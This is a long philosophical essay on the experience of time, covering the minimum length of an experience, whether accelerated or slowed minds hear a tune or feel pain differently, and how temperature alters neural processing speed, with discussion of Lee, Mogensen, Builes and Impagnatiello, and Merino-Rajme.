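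The range is wide partly because it combines different senses and tasks. Dainton separates them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)*. Robert Efron asked people to compare the lengths of sights and sounds that immediately followed one another. He concluded that any stimulus shorter than about 120 or 130 milliseconds produces an experience of the same minimal length, somewhere between 120 and 240 milliseconds for vision and 120 and 170 for hearing. Coren, Ward and Enns put the minimum between 25 and 150 milliseconds, depending on the task. Ernst Mach found that stimuli of 40 milliseconds or less seem to have no duration at all, but how long the experience of such a "time point" lasts in clock time is a separate question.

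However short a flash is, the experience of it has a minimum length. That length varies with the kind of flash and with how far the eye has adapted to the light, which suggests that it is set by the visual system rather than by a limit on experience as such. The minimum also differs between the senses. If a law of consciousness set one minimum for every experience, it could be no higher than the lowest human figure, 25 milliseconds, so something about eyes and brains would have to explain why visual experiences last 120 milliseconds or more. If that kind of explanation accounts for the 120 milliseconds, it is hard to see why the 25 milliseconds should need a law.

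Efron's experiment would also come out the same at any speed. A flash persists in the accelerated listener's visual system for a millionth of the usual time, and she compares it with sounds shortened by the same factor. Efron also found that when a red disk appears for 10 milliseconds and a green one replaces it for another 10, people see a single yellow flash. The accelerated listener's disks would last 10 nanoseconds each, and she too would report yellow, because her visual system fuses the colors a million times faster.

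Another reason for caution is that Efron measured how short a whole experience can be, not whether it has shorter experiences as parts. An extensionalist can accept that a flash always produces at least 120 milliseconds of experience and still hold that each half of that experience is also an experience. The Encyclopedia says that both extensional and retentional models can accommodate a minimum duration, though extensional models don't predict one.

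### Minimal Positive Duration

The philosophical version of the idea concerns those parts. David Builes and Michele Odisseas Impagnatiello state it precisely in order to attack it, in *Experience and Time: A Metaphysical Approach*. They call an experience *basic* if you do not have it in virtue of having any other experience. Hearing a whole song isn't basic, since you hear it by hearing its chords. Their target is *Minimal Positive Duration*:

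If a basic experience makes you conscious at a time t, that experience occupies an interval that includes t and lasts at least L, where L is some fixed length of time greater than zero.

They think the thesis is plausible. They first give the extensionalist's reason, that only an experience spread out in time could account for our awareness of change. It is also hard to conceive of a durationless pain, such as that of someone who exists for a single instant and spends it in agony. Finally, the brain processes that go with experiences take time, so if an experience occupies the same interval as its brain process, as Geoffrey Lee holds, it takes time too.

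None of this counts against an experience that lasts 0.75 microseconds. The tune still changes within that time, the pain would still have a duration, and the processes that accompany the experience take a millionth as long as ours. Builes and Impagnatiello support a minimum for human beings by observing that one note flows into another over milliseconds, not picoseconds, but that is true only of minds that run at our speed. They also say that the thesis covers only the experiences that you, a human organism, will in fact have, not those of other possible creatures. They suggest half the Planck time as a safe value for L. The Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, so the accelerated tune would last more than 10³⁷ times as long as that minimum.

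Ruling out the accelerated listener would require the much stronger claim that no possible mind can have an experience shorter than some length well above a microsecond. The argument against the weaker claim is still relevant, because if it works, it also refutes the stronger one.

### Conscious since before the Big Bang

The argument starts from a case called Two Rooms. You are staring at a red wall, and in another room an exact duplicate of you is staring at an identical wall. Just after noon, a bomb destroys the other room. Builes and Impagnatiello think your duplicate was clearly conscious at noon, because nothing in that room had gone differently up to then. If a quantum event with a chance of one half determined whether the bomb went off, denying that your duplicate was conscious at noon would imply that there was a chance of one half at noon that your duplicate was *already* conscious,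 which they find absurd.

They conclude that consciousness is not wholly dependent on the future. If you are conscious at t, then some experience that makes you so must not run on past t. Combined with Minimal Positive Duration, this leads somewhere strange:

1. You are conscious at t, so you have an experience that makes you conscious at t and does not extend beyond it.
2. That experience lasts at least L, so you were already conscious at t − L.
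3. The same reasoning applies at t − L, so you were conscious at t − 2L, and in general at t − NL for every whole number N.

If L is 100 milliseconds, ten steps take you back a second and 864,000 steps take you back a day. The series doesn't stop at your birth or at the Big Bang. Since nobody has been conscious forever, at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

Repeating the small step resembles the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Builes and Impagnatiello reply that consciousness, unlike being a heap, probably isn't vague. They add that choosing a tiny L removes most of the vagueness that might matter, because every basic experience would then definitely last at least that long.

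A defender of the minimum can give the other answer about Two Rooms. Whether a plane is five minutes from take-off uncontroversially depends on what happens next. If being conscious at noon is derivative in the same way, it can depend on what happens just afterwards. Builes and Impagnatiello admit that this is their opponents' best reply, and that it suits people who think of consciousness as a higher-level biological phenomenon, like digestion. The reply suits them less well if the minimum is long. For an ordinary mind with an L of 100 milliseconds, the dependence extends at most a tenth of a second ahead, but for the accelerated mind it would span nearly 28 hours of mental life.

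In *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration* (2018), Richard Yetter Chappell tries to avoid the dilemma. He supposes that an experience takes at least 100 milliseconds, and divides a second of pleasure into twenty equal parts. If the subject feels pleasure during the first 50 milliseconds, then whether she feels it depends on whether someone knocks her out at the end of them. If she doesn't feel pleasure then, the same reasoning applies to the other nineteen parts, and she enjoys a second of pleasure without enjoying any twentieth of it. Chappell suggests that a dualist can avoid this problem by saying that brain activity causes experience, which is a separate thing. The pleasure might begin only after 100 milliseconds of activity and continue for 100 milliseconds after the activity stops.

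If the 100-millisecond delay is clock time, the experience of a mind at k = 0.000001 runs more than a subjective day behind her thoughts. If the operators play her the tune once and switch her off, she never experiences it. But Chappell's proposal doesn't require the delay to be fixed in clock time. It could equally be the time that a certain amount of activity takes.

### A short slice and a fast whole

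Much of the resistance to the idea of very brief experiences probably comes from imagining an ordinary experience cut short. Treanor's *The Whence and Whither of Experience* explains well why cutting matters. Someone who sits in a chair for an hour is sitting at every instant of it, but someone who sails round the world in a year doesn't do so on any one day, because each day contains only a stage of the voyage. Running is like the voyage, so nobody runs in a world Treanor imagines that endlessly repeats one millisecond of an Olympic sprint. Its eight figures only move forward about ten millimetres and fall back again.

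Neural processes also take time. If a world lasted only an attosecond (a billionth of a billionth of a second) and copied a slice of ours, no neural process would occur in it. Treanor argues that if experiences fill every instant of their duration, this world would still contain experience, so neural processes wouldn't be fundamental to experience. He prefers to say that experience happens over a stretch of time, as running does. When you feel a radiator's heat for five seconds, your experience presents the heat as present throughout, but the experience itself need not be present at every instant.

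On this view, a piece of our lives can be too short to contain an experience. That limit doesn't apply to the accelerated listener, because in 0.75 microseconds she goes through every stage that an ordinary listener goes through in 0.75 seconds. Similarly, if every runner in a ten-second sprint went a million times faster, the race would last ten microseconds and still have a winner.

Mogensen makes a related point about the theory that experience comes in separate percepts. He knows of no reason to think that percepts would stay the same length if they came more often, rather than become proportionally shorter.

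### Experiences with no length at all

Builes and Impagnatiello defend the opposite extreme, which they call Time-Slice Internalism. On this view, basic experiences occur at instants, and given the laws connecting mind and body, your experience at an instant depends only on your intrinsic physical state at that instant. Objects likewise have mass and charge at an instant. They say it would seem arbitrary if a fundamental property took 173 milliseconds to have rather than some other length of time. The same objection applies to any law that imposed a minimum of 25 milliseconds on every possible mind.

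If Time-Slice Internalism is right, there is no minimum duration that an accelerated mind's experience could fall short of, but that experience may still differ from ours. One objection to the view is that a duplicate of someone in pain, frozen for ever in the same state, would be in pain for ever. (A mind slowed by a factor of k approaches this case as k grows without limit.) Defenders reply that the state that goes with pain includes causal powers, which would make a true duplicate carry on moving. But an accelerated listener's powers produce their effects a million times faster, so at no instant is she an exact duplicate of an ordinary listener. The view therefore leaves open whether the two listeners have the same experience. A version without such powers could ignore speed, but it would imply that the frozen duplicate is in pain for ever.

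They regard the slowness of neural processes as perhaps the strongest objection to their view. They answer that neuroscience depends largely on what people notice and report, so it would give a coarse picture of experience even if experience were as fine-grained as time itself.

Retentionalists disagree over the same issue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* explains. For those who take experiences to be momentary, as Broad did, there is no minimum duration, and the accelerated listener has the same series of experiences in a millionth of the time. Lee's atoms do take time, and one lasting 100 milliseconds shrinks to a tenth of a microsecond at k = 0.000001. If clock time determines whether a process is "too short lived" for experience, the accelerated listener may have no experiences at all. But if a process is too short only when too little happens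 in it, the shrunken atom is no less able to be an experience than the stretched one.

### Which combinations keep the tune

The listener can hear the whole accelerated tune, and only the tune, only if her specious present shortens as her processing speeds up and her experiences can be as brief as that processing makes them.

| Account | Span of the present | Minimum length of an experience | What happens to the tune at k = 0.000001 |
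|---|---|---|---|
| Extensional | Fixed at 0.75 s | None, or below 0.75 s | It merges into nearly nine days of mental life |
| Extensional | Scales | None, or scales | She hears it as a whole in 0.75 microseconds |
| Extensional | Scales | Fixed at 25 ms | She has no experience of it |
| Retentional, momentary | Depends on what the state presents | None | She hears it as a whole |
| Retentional, atomic | Depends on what the state presents | Scales | She hears it as a whole |
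| Retentional, atomic | Depends on what the state presents | Fixed at 25 ms | No atom lasts long enough to present it |

Dainton probably doesn't need a minimum duration for experience. Builes and Impagnatiello mention a 2014 paper in which he defends the idea that experience is infinitely divisible, meaning that every part has shorter parts. His difficulty is still the length of the window.

Hearing the tune as a whole doesn't guarantee that it feels as long as it used to. If each second on the clock contributed one second of felt time, the accelerated tune would keep its rhythm and feel a million times shorter. On Phillips's relative account, it should feel the same length, provided his basic stretches shrink with the processing. For a retentionalist, the answer again depends on what determines felt length. If it is the number of seconds the state represents, then even a strictly momentary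 experience, which needs no minimum duration, could present all three notes in order and make them seem to last less than a microsecond.

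## A pain felt at different processing speeds

Unlike a three-note tune, an hour of pain is too long to fit into one specious present. If each specious present lasts 0.75 seconds, it takes 4,800 of them, end to end, to fill the hour. Someone could know how long each of these stretches feels without knowing how long the hour feels, or whether the hour has a felt length. Geoffrey Lee and Andreas Mogensen both approach the question through pain. Most people have firm views about which of two pains they would rather avoid, while few have any about how long a tune would feel to a faster brain.

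### An hour at double speed

Lee describes a choice between two sessions of pain. Both last an hour by the clock, and the pain has the same steady intensity throughout. Just before one of them, all the processing in your brain will double in speed. You know that this hour will be, in some sense, exactly like two hours of the same pain at ordinary speed. The commonsense choice is the session at ordinary speed.

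In Lee's example, the pain lasts a full hour, during which the fast brain gets through two hours' worth of activity. This differs from uniformly slowing or speeding up a whole episode, where the fast brain would finish the ordinary hour's activity in thirty minutes.

One way to measure the pain in an episode is to add up its intensity from moment to moment. If i(t) is the intensity at time t, the total is

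∫ i(t) dt.

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed a measure of this kind in 1997, using clock time. By that measure, Lee's two sessions contain equal amounts of pain. Lee thinks most people would, on reflection, prefer to add up the intensity over felt time. If felt time passes at r(t) seconds\* per second (the starred seconds are Dainton's units of felt duration), the total becomes

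∫ i(t) r(t) dt.

With r = 1 in the ordinary session and r = 2 in the fast one, the fast session contains twice as much pain, which matches common sense. But this calculation holds only if a stretch of experience really has a length in seconds\*.

To examine that assumption, Lee introduces two subjects, Quickly and Slowly, who differ permanently in the way that the two sessions do. A sound that lasts t seconds feels to Slowly the way a sound twice as long feels to Quickly. The names describe how fast the world seems to go, so Slowly is the one with the faster brain. (They are easy to confuse, and Lee seems to swap them himself when he imagines the pair watching a film at different speeds.)

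Neither Quickly nor Slowly has to be under an illusion, since each perceives the world in their normal way. Mogensen adds that time would surely seem to pass neither fast nor slowly to a mind working at its normal speed. So the difference between them can't be the strange feeling of slowed time that accident survivors report.

A tempting explanation is that any stretch of the stream of consciousness has an intrinsic felt length, which is part of what the experience is like. Lee calls this a phenomenal metric. On this view, five minutes of Slowly's stream has twice the felt length of five minutes of Quickly's. Lee cites Dainton as holding this view or something close to it.

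Even if there is a phenomenal metric, it does not by itself settle what happens when a mind slows. Suppose a pain at k = 1 lasts 60 seconds by the clock and has a felt duration of 60 seconds\*. At k = 1000 it lasts 60,000 seconds by the clock. Its felt duration might still be 60 seconds\*, with felt time passing a thousand times more slowly, or it might be 60,000 seconds\*, with felt time passing at its old rate. Lee points out that a subject does not feel this rate, because it is felt time divided by clock time, and clock time is not part of what the experience is like. The common-sense verdict on the fast hour assumes that felt time keeps pace with processing, which favours the answer of 60 seconds\*.

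### Why Lee rejects the metric

Lee thinks there is no phenomenal metric. Part of his evidence is the oddball effect. Someone sees a series of identical stimuli of equal duration, interrupted by an odd one, such as one that is larger or moving. The odd stimulus lasts as long as the others but vividly appears to last longer. If this happens because the stream of experience stretches, everything else the person is experiencing at that moment should stretch too. But Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman found that when an odd sound seems longer than it is, a light flickering at the same time does not appear to flicker more slowly.

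The explanation may be that the brain has no single clock. *The significance of temporal experience*, Phillips's introduction to a handbook on temporal experience, describes Alan Johnston's case for separate timing mechanisms for particular senses or tasks. A defender of the metric could accept this and give each sense its own metric. Lee compares the result to a fabric woven from strips of rubber that stretch independently, and asks how many strips there are supposed to be.

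That question is awkward, but it matters less for the fast hour. Doubling the speed of all the processing in a brain also doubles the speed of every timing mechanism, so every strip would stretch equally. The oddball effect is evidence against a single metric for the whole stream, but not against the idea that the pain has a felt length that has doubled.

A defender might also say that the oddball effect concerns how long the *stimulus* seems to last, not how long the experience of it feels. This reply would protect the metric, but if the apparent length of events is independent of the metric, then the metric can't explain why the same event seems longer to Slowly than to Quickly, as it was supposed to.

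Lee's second argument starts from his atomism, the view that an experience of change has no shorter experiences as parts. Each of these atomic experiences can present events as lasting for some time, and perhaps each has a felt length of its own. But a five-minute pain is a series of atoms, and nothing joins their felt times into one dimension. An atom can even present the same two events in a different order from the atom before it.

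Extensionalists have no such difficulty. If the experience of a long note contains the experiences of its parts, the whole experience can have a felt length, which can be greater for a longer note. An hour is too long to be a single unified experience, but Lee sees no problem in extending the notion of felt length to longer stretches. His argument therefore shows that atomists should reject the metric, but an extensionalist can instead treat the metric as a reason to reject atomism.

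An atomist who wanted to keep the metric could try to build it out of something else, such as the density of experience. Slow motion, after all, seems to pack more detail into each second. Lee lists several things that "more" might mean:

- how improbable the perceived scene was beforehand;
- how large the brain's representation of it is;
- how finely the senses resolve it in space or time;
- how many events in it could serve as cues to the passage of time.

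He gives everyday counterexamples. Hearing resolves time much more finely than vision does, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing your eyes cuts off a great deal of information without making time seem to speed up.

Lee's more general objection is that density can affect felt length only through a clock. The brain might well estimate elapsed time from how much information it has processed, much as a driver might estimate the length of a journey from the petrol used. The information would then cause an impression of duration without constituting one. A creature with rich experiences but no timing mechanism would have plenty of information and no sense of duration, while another could have excellent timing circuits that were unaffected by how much information came in. Lee raises the same objection to Phillips's proposal that people perceive durations partly in relation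 to their own thinking. He says that more thought per second makes no difference to felt duration unless some mechanism uses the thought to measure time.

We can't use the fast hour to test whether Lee is right about this, because the brain's information flow and its clocks both double in speed. A test would have to speed up the brain's processing without changing its timing mechanisms. Lee's account implies that the hour would then feel like an hour.

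### Pains that match at every moment

Without the metric, Lee runs into what he calls a paradox. Suppose Quickly and Slowly both feel pain of the same constant intensity for five minutes. If atomism is true, what their experience is like over the five minutes depends only on what it is like at each moment. So there seems to be no relevant difference between the two pains, even though time passes at a different rate for each subject.

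The same reasoning applies to the two sessions in the original choice. At each moment of the fast hour, the pain is as intense as at the corresponding moment of the ordinary hour, so the common-sense choice appears to be between two pains that are alike in every respect that matters. Slowly may have more thoughts during the pain and may think it has lasted longer, but Lee counts those as facts about what accompanies the pain, not about the pain itself.

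Lee's stage-by-stage matching of five minutes with fifteen also applies to steady pains. So on his view, neither processing nor clock time determines the *amount* of pain in a steady episode, and there may be no such amount.

The result depends heavily on the pain being steady. Suppose instead that it throbs once a second at ordinary speed, and that the brain's own activity produces the throbbing. The ordinary hour then has 3,600 throbs and the fast hour has 7,200, so no pairing that keeps the moments in order can match them throb for throb. The fast hour does match two ordinary hours this way, as we would intuitively expect. An atomist can therefore say that the fast session contains more throbs without appealing to a phenomenal metric. Likewise, a musical performance with three notes can't be matched note for note with one that has six.

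Lee doesn't discuss throbbing pains, and they may not help him much. We can total a throbbing pain only by counting its throbs. If the throbbing becomes fainter and finally disappears, the fast hour goes from being exactly like two ordinary hours to being exactly like any number of them, although the pain has hardly changed. It would be strange if a barely noticeable throb determined whether a pain has an amount.

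### How long the pain seemed

Lee proposes the retrospective view, on which the felt length of a long episode is just how long it later seems to have lasted. On this view, the fast hour probably feels like two hours, because it later seems to have lasted that long.

The conclusion for a uniformly slowed mind is even simpler, though Lee doesn't draw it. Forming an impression of how long something lasted is part of the mind's processing, so a program that looks back on a one-minute pain at k = 1 will have the same impression of its length when the program is run at k = 1000. The pain feels equally long on both runs, in the only sense in which Lee thinks it has a felt length.

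Lee acknowledges that you would hardly think a session of pain any less bad if someone promised to interfere with your memory afterwards so that it seemed to have been very short. He compares this offer to anaesthetics that are said to leave the pain in place but prevent patients from remembering it. A felt length that depends on later impressions doesn't seem to be the length people care about when they dread a long pain.

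Impressions of a pain's length also vary after it ends. The pain may seem long a moment later and shorter the next day, and a pain intense enough to disorient someone may leave no impression of its length at all. Lee accepts these consequences. He argues that introspection doesn't contradict his view, because the belief that an hour of pain differs intrinsically from five minutes is a natural piece of theory, not something people observe.

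Lee does answer one further objection. If Quickly and Slowly have different but accurate impressions of their pains, those impressions must be about some feature of the pains. A believer in the metric will say that the feature is phenomenal duration. Lee replies that the same puzzle arises for events outside the mind. A thunderclap also seems longer to Slowly than to Quickly, though it has no phenomenal duration. In both cases the impression could be of a relation between how long something lasts and how fast the subject's own timing processes run.

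Lee gave this answer in a draft he circulated in 2013, and he later became more doubtful about it. In his 2017 chapter "Making Sense of Subjective Time", he again asks how experience could flow at different rates for two individuals without either being under an illusion. One of his cases is a uniformly sped-up human. Phillips reports that Lee considers a simple account on which people experience durations relative to the rate of an internal process, finds serious difficulties in it, and leaves the puzzle open.

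### One pain at two clock speeds

Lee keeps the clock time of a pain the same and varies how much processing happens in it. Mogensen does the reverse in his case of Simone, whose recorded neural activity becomes a simulation run at different speeds. A pain from her life that lasts one minute at k = 1 lasts an hour at k = 60. The computer goes through the same steps on both runs, and Simone's simulated successor says the same things about how much it hurt.

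Mogensen compares how bad the pain is in the slow and fast runs to test whether clock time or felt duration measures the amount of pain. Many people find it obvious that the slow run is no worse for the person who lives through it. If they are right, the amount of pain doesn't depend on clock time, and felt duration looks like the natural alternative. Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that felt duration would explain the equality well, but he doesn't think anyone has given a good reason to believe that the two runs are equally bad.

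One reason people give is that the computation is the same at any speed. If a mind is just the kind of computation that a Turing machine performs, the time it takes can't affect what the mind is like, because the definition of that computation doesn't include timing.

Mogensen replies that this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about the mind. Critics of computational theories, such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, have long objected that these models leave out timing, even though mental processes unfold in real time. Defenders usually answer by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Both sides therefore agree that the model is incomplete without timing, so the fact that it omits time is no evidence that time doesn't matter.

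A commenter named Michael tried to defend the argument without relying on computation. He asked readers to imagine two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one in half the time. Signals travel twice as fast in the faster brain, and the gaps between firings are half as long. In his view, any plausible theory should imply that the two brains contain the same total pleasure or pain.

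Mogensen answered that the difficulty returns for any model that lists mental states in order but omits how long they last. He stressed that he had argued only that an argument from a timeless model fails to show that the two brains are equal in value, not that they differ in value. When Michael asked what such a model leaves unexplained, Mogensen said it was just the fact that experience unfolds in time.

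This reply works against an argument based on what a model omits, but Michael's example doesn't have to be read as one. He includes timing in his description of the two brains, one of which takes half as long as the other, and claims that this difference doesn't affect the total. A complete theory of consciousness could specify the duration of every step and still imply that he is right. Mogensen is right that this is so far an intuition and not an argument, but his objection doesn't refute it.

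He is also not committed to the view that objective duration matters fundamentally. In the introduction to the working paper, he gives some credence to the idea that neither objective nor subjective duration does, and that longer pains are worse for reasons that have nothing essentially to do with time.

### One second and two seconds

The other reason people give for treating the runs as equal is that the person in the simulation can't tell them apart. Mogensen points out that six minutes of pain may seem, at the end, just like one minute of pain with false memories of the previous five. Those experiences are clearly not equally bad, but they are indistinguishable only in their last minute. So he requires that the subject be unable to tell the experiences apart at *any* point, which means pairing each moment of one with a moment of the other.

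One proposal is that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell any pair apart. This is more neutral than pairing the moments by the clock or by stages of the computation, either of which would assume an answer to the question at issue.

Mogensen's counterexample is a very simple mind. It comes into existence, feels a steady pain for one second and vanishes. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds, just enough for a specious present. Now let the same mind have the same pain for two seconds. The function

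f(t) = 2t

pairs every instant of the first pain with an instant of the second, and the mind could not tell the members of any pair apart. By the neutral definition, the two pains are indistinguishable. But the second is surely worse, since it is just like the first at every moment and goes on for twice as long. Indistinguishable pains can therefore differ in how bad they are, and the argument that Simone's runs must be equal fails.

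This mapping produced Lee's paradox, and Mogensen refers to Lee's discussion of it, but the two draw opposite conclusions. Lee maintains that pains which match at every moment are alike in what matters, and concludes that the longer pain has no more of what matters. Mogensen is certain that the longer pain is worse, and concludes that matching at every moment isn't enough for two pains to be alike in this way. Most people will agree with Mogensen that two seconds of pain are worse than one, but this doesn't explain what the extra second adds.

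The simple mind's second pain lasts twice as long by the clock and involves twice as much processing. Someone who measures pain by processing can therefore agree that it is worse and still hold that Simone's runs are equal. To separate the two measures, we would have to run the one-second pain at k = 2. It would then last two seconds but involve no more processing than before, and it is far less obvious that this slowed pain would be worse. Mogensen's example shows that indistinguishable pains need not be equal, but it doesn't support measuring pain by clock time rather than by processing.

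A reader parodied the neutral definition in the discussion of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper. In the parody, two ranges of numbers are mathematically indistinguishable if their members pair off one to one. The numbers from 0 to 1 would then be indistinguishable from those from 0 to 2, even though the ranges differ in length. The reader suspected that the definition for experiences seems plausible only because of the same mistake. Mogensen replied that he also requires the subject to be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

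That is a fair reply, but the parody shows that the neutral definition ignores how long the parts of an experience last, because it lets the pairing stretch the experience. If we forbid stretching, we need to say whether the parts should keep their length in seconds or in processing steps, which is the question the neutral definition was meant to avoid.

Mogensen's post also considers an argument by analogy that he left out of the paper. If two people receive the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, what matters is how intense the pain feels, not how strong the current was. Jason Schukraft, who has written about the experience of time in animals, suggests treating duration the same way. Mogensen thinks the strength of the current corresponds to how long your hand was on the stove, and the intensity of the pain to how long the burning sensation lasted. On this reading, the analogy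 shows that the duration of the experience (O, in Dainton's terms) matters more than the duration of the stimulus (T), but not that felt duration (S) matters more than O. A later response to Mogensen, *The Subject in Subjective Time*, adds that the analogy leaves out an obvious reason for caring about duration, which is that it measures how much of an experience there is.

### Counting frames

If experience comes in separate pieces, counting them may be a simple way to measure how much of it there is. The nineteenth-century naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer thought that our basic standard for measuring time is the rate at which moments of experience follow one another. *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (Merino-Rajme 2014) develops the idea in a form that applies to everyday life.

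Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, starts from the idea that a whole event can feel short although none of its parts do. You leave a good party after three hours feeling that it has only just begun. Yet nobody seemed to talk unusually fast, and when a glass fell, it seemed to fall at the ordinary speed. A dull film feels twice as long as it is, though the actors seem to speak at a normal speed. You were not unconscious for most of the party, so that cannot explain why it felt short. Forgetting cannot explain it either, because you would have forgotten about as much of a less enjoyable party that felt much longer.

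Merino-Rajme suggests that the mind works as a clock whose ticks are *experienced quanta*. A quantum is a brief stretch that a person experiences as a tightly unified whole, such as the ding-dong of a doorbell or a dancer's leap, and she offers it as a way of understanding the specious present. Each quantum counts as one unit of felt duration, and a long event feels as long as the number of quanta you have the impression of having noticed. You notice fewer quanta at a party, where your attention is on other things, than during a film when your attention drifts from the screen. An event shorter than a quantum feels as long as the fraction of a quantum it seems to take up. A leap and a three-hour party can therefore have felt lengths on the same scale.

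Some evidence suggests that experience comes in separate frames. People looking at a spinning wheel in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film, where the camera catches only separate moments. Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets. Two opposite offsets cancel if they occur within about 450 milliseconds of each other. But with offsets at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancel, even though the second and third are much closer together. A continuously sliding window should have combined the second with the third. Separate windows of about 450 milliseconds would explain why those two don't combine. Mogensen finds this kind of evidence fairly persuasive, but notes that the psychologist Peter White does not.

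On a theory that counts frames, the effect of processing speed depends on what determines a frame's length. The table is based on the assumption that each quantum lasts 0.75 seconds at ordinary speed and begins when the previous one ends.

| Session of pain | Clock time | Quanta, if their length scales with k | Quanta, if they always last 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 1 hour | 4,800 | 4,800 |
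| Lee's hour at double speed | 1 hour | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| Ordinary hour slowed, k = 1000 | Nearly 6 weeks | 4,800 | 4,800,000 |
| Ordinary hour sped up, k = 0.000001 | 3.6 milliseconds | 4,800 | Less than one |

If specious presents scale with processing speed, counting them agrees with common sense about Lee's fast hour and with the intuition that Simone's runs are equal. If their length is fixed, counting them only measures clock time. So until we know which is true, we can't work out how long a slowed pain feels by counting specious presents.

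Merino-Rajme may be able to avoid this problem, because on her account felt length depends on the quanta a person *notices*. Noticing quanta and forming an impression of their number are both part of the processing, so the slowed sufferer forms the same impression whether or not quanta have a fixed length. If they do, the impression is too low by a factor of a thousand. But an impression that is too low is also what makes the party feel short, so Merino-Rajme could say that the slowed hour feels like an hour however many quanta it contains.

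Mogensen would drop this part of the theory. He thinks it natural to suppose that people are unaware of the frames themselves, and he prefers to count them. A person could still notice a change in frame rate indirectly, by seeing details that usually blur together. But if we only count frames, the answer again depends on the window, as in the table.

### Whether more frames mean more pain

Mogensen finds the frame theory plausible as an account of felt duration, but he doubts that the number of frames measures how much pain there is. It seems possible for a mind to have continuous experience, with no frames. A minute of such a mind's pain could be said to contain no separate experiences, infinitely many, or exactly one. If it contains one, eight hours of uninterrupted pain would be no worse for that mind than one second. The other answers also give absurd results. So he looks for a reason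 why dividing a pain into more frames should make it worse.

He finds a partial reason in how pain varies over time. Suppose a pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. A mind that blurs the two into an average of 5 has a pain with a badness of 25. A mind with a faster frame rate feels the two intensities separately, so the average badness is (4 + 64)/2, or 34. But this argument doesn't apply to a steady pain, which has no peaks. It also relies on a guess that blurred pains are averages.

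His other suggestion is that consciousness may flicker on and off unnoticed, so that pain comes in bursts with gaps between them. Suppose each burst lasts 20 milliseconds and each gap 80. Pain then fills a fifth of the hour. If a faster frame rate shortens the gaps but not the bursts, so that a new burst begins every 50 milliseconds, pain fills two-fifths of the hour, and there is twice as much of it. There is a limit to this effect. Once the gaps have gone, the pain is continuous, and there is only five times as much as at the start. In general, bursts of x milliseconds with gaps of y allow an increase by a factor of at most

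1 + y/x.

A mind a million times faster than ours would suffer a million times as much in an hour only if it could feel an ordinary hour's worth of pain in about a millionth of an hour.

Even then, as Mogensen says, the gaps would support measuring suffering by clock time. The faster mind would suffer more because it was in pain for more clock time, not because the pain felt longer. The suggestion also fails to support the common-sense view of Lee's fast hour. When *everything* in a brain runs at double speed, the bursts of pain should shrink to 10 milliseconds and the gaps to 40. Pain still fills a fifth of the hour, as it did before.

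Vasco, another commenter, argued that time itself is discrete and that an experience is a sequence of states, which, like the sequence of whole numbers, cannot speed up or slow down. He took the badness of an experience to be the sum of the badness of its states. But he also allowed that repeating its states could slow an experience. If 1 stands for consciousness and 0 for its absence, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 at half speed, and its total doubles from 2 to 4. Mogensen replied that the smallest units of physical time need not correspond to frames of experience or steps of a computation, so the same computation could take more or fewer of them. Counting units of physical time amounts to measuring clock time in very small steps.

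The bursts might also have no length at all. Pruss (2015) imagines a computer that feels pain only as it jumps from one state to the next. Each jump is instantaneous and is followed by a nanosecond of stillness, so the total time the computer spends in pain is zero. Michael made a similar objection to Mogensen, arguing that if frames of experience are instantaneous, their durations always add up to zero, so it makes more sense to count them. In that case, Simone's two runs contain the same number of frames and the same amount of pain, and the slower run only has longer gaps between frames.

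Mogensen found this objection interesting. His first thought was that it may be part of a broader puzzle about things that have zero measure but aren't nothing, such as events that have zero probability but could still happen.

Counting instants works for Pruss's computer because any stretch of its pain contains a definite number of them. In a continuous mind, one second contains as many instants as two, as the function f(t) = 2t shows, so counting them doesn't work. Michael suggested measuring pains by duration first and counting instants only to break ties. On that rule, a continuous pain of any length outweighs every pain that Pruss's computer could have, however many times the computer jumped.

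## Brains and animals that run slower or faster

Human brains normally run at about the same speed, but temperature can change it. Cooling slows the chemical processes behind a neuron's signals, though mild cooling leaves the signals largely intact. Species may also differ in speed, and some writers look for evidence of this in how fast a light must flicker before an animal sees it as steady. None of these cases slows a whole mind together with its surroundings.

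### How evenly cold slows a nervous system

Biologists measure sensitivity to temperature by Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when it becomes 10 °C warmer. If everything in a brain had the same Q10, cooling it by d degrees would slow it uniformly, with

k = Q10^(d/10).

With a Q10 of 2, a thousandfold slowdown would take about 100 degrees of cooling, but neurons stop firing at around 30 degrees below normal.

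Even mild cooling slows some brain processes more than others. *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior* (Banerjee, Egger and Long, 2021) gives a Q10 of about 1.3 for signal speed along nerve fibres, 2 for the rate of repeated firing and 4 for a slow rhythm in one part of the guinea pig brain. A brain 10 degrees colder would therefore run some processes at three-quarters of their usual speed and others at a quarter.

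Some circuits nevertheless keep their relative timing when their speed changes. The roughly 30 neurons that control a crab's stomach keep producing their rhythm after removal from the animal. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed seven of these isolated circuits from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, while each type of neuron kept firing at the same point in the cycle. Read from 23 down to 7 °C, the same data show a slowdown with k of about 4, which the formula y(t) = x(t/k) nearly fits.

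A uniform change in speed describes the firing pattern but not the processes underneath. On the Q10 values that Tang and colleagues measured, warming that makes one potassium current shut off about eight times faster only doubles the overall conductance of the neuron's membrane. Similarly, lowering a computer's clock rate slows its steps but not its transistors.

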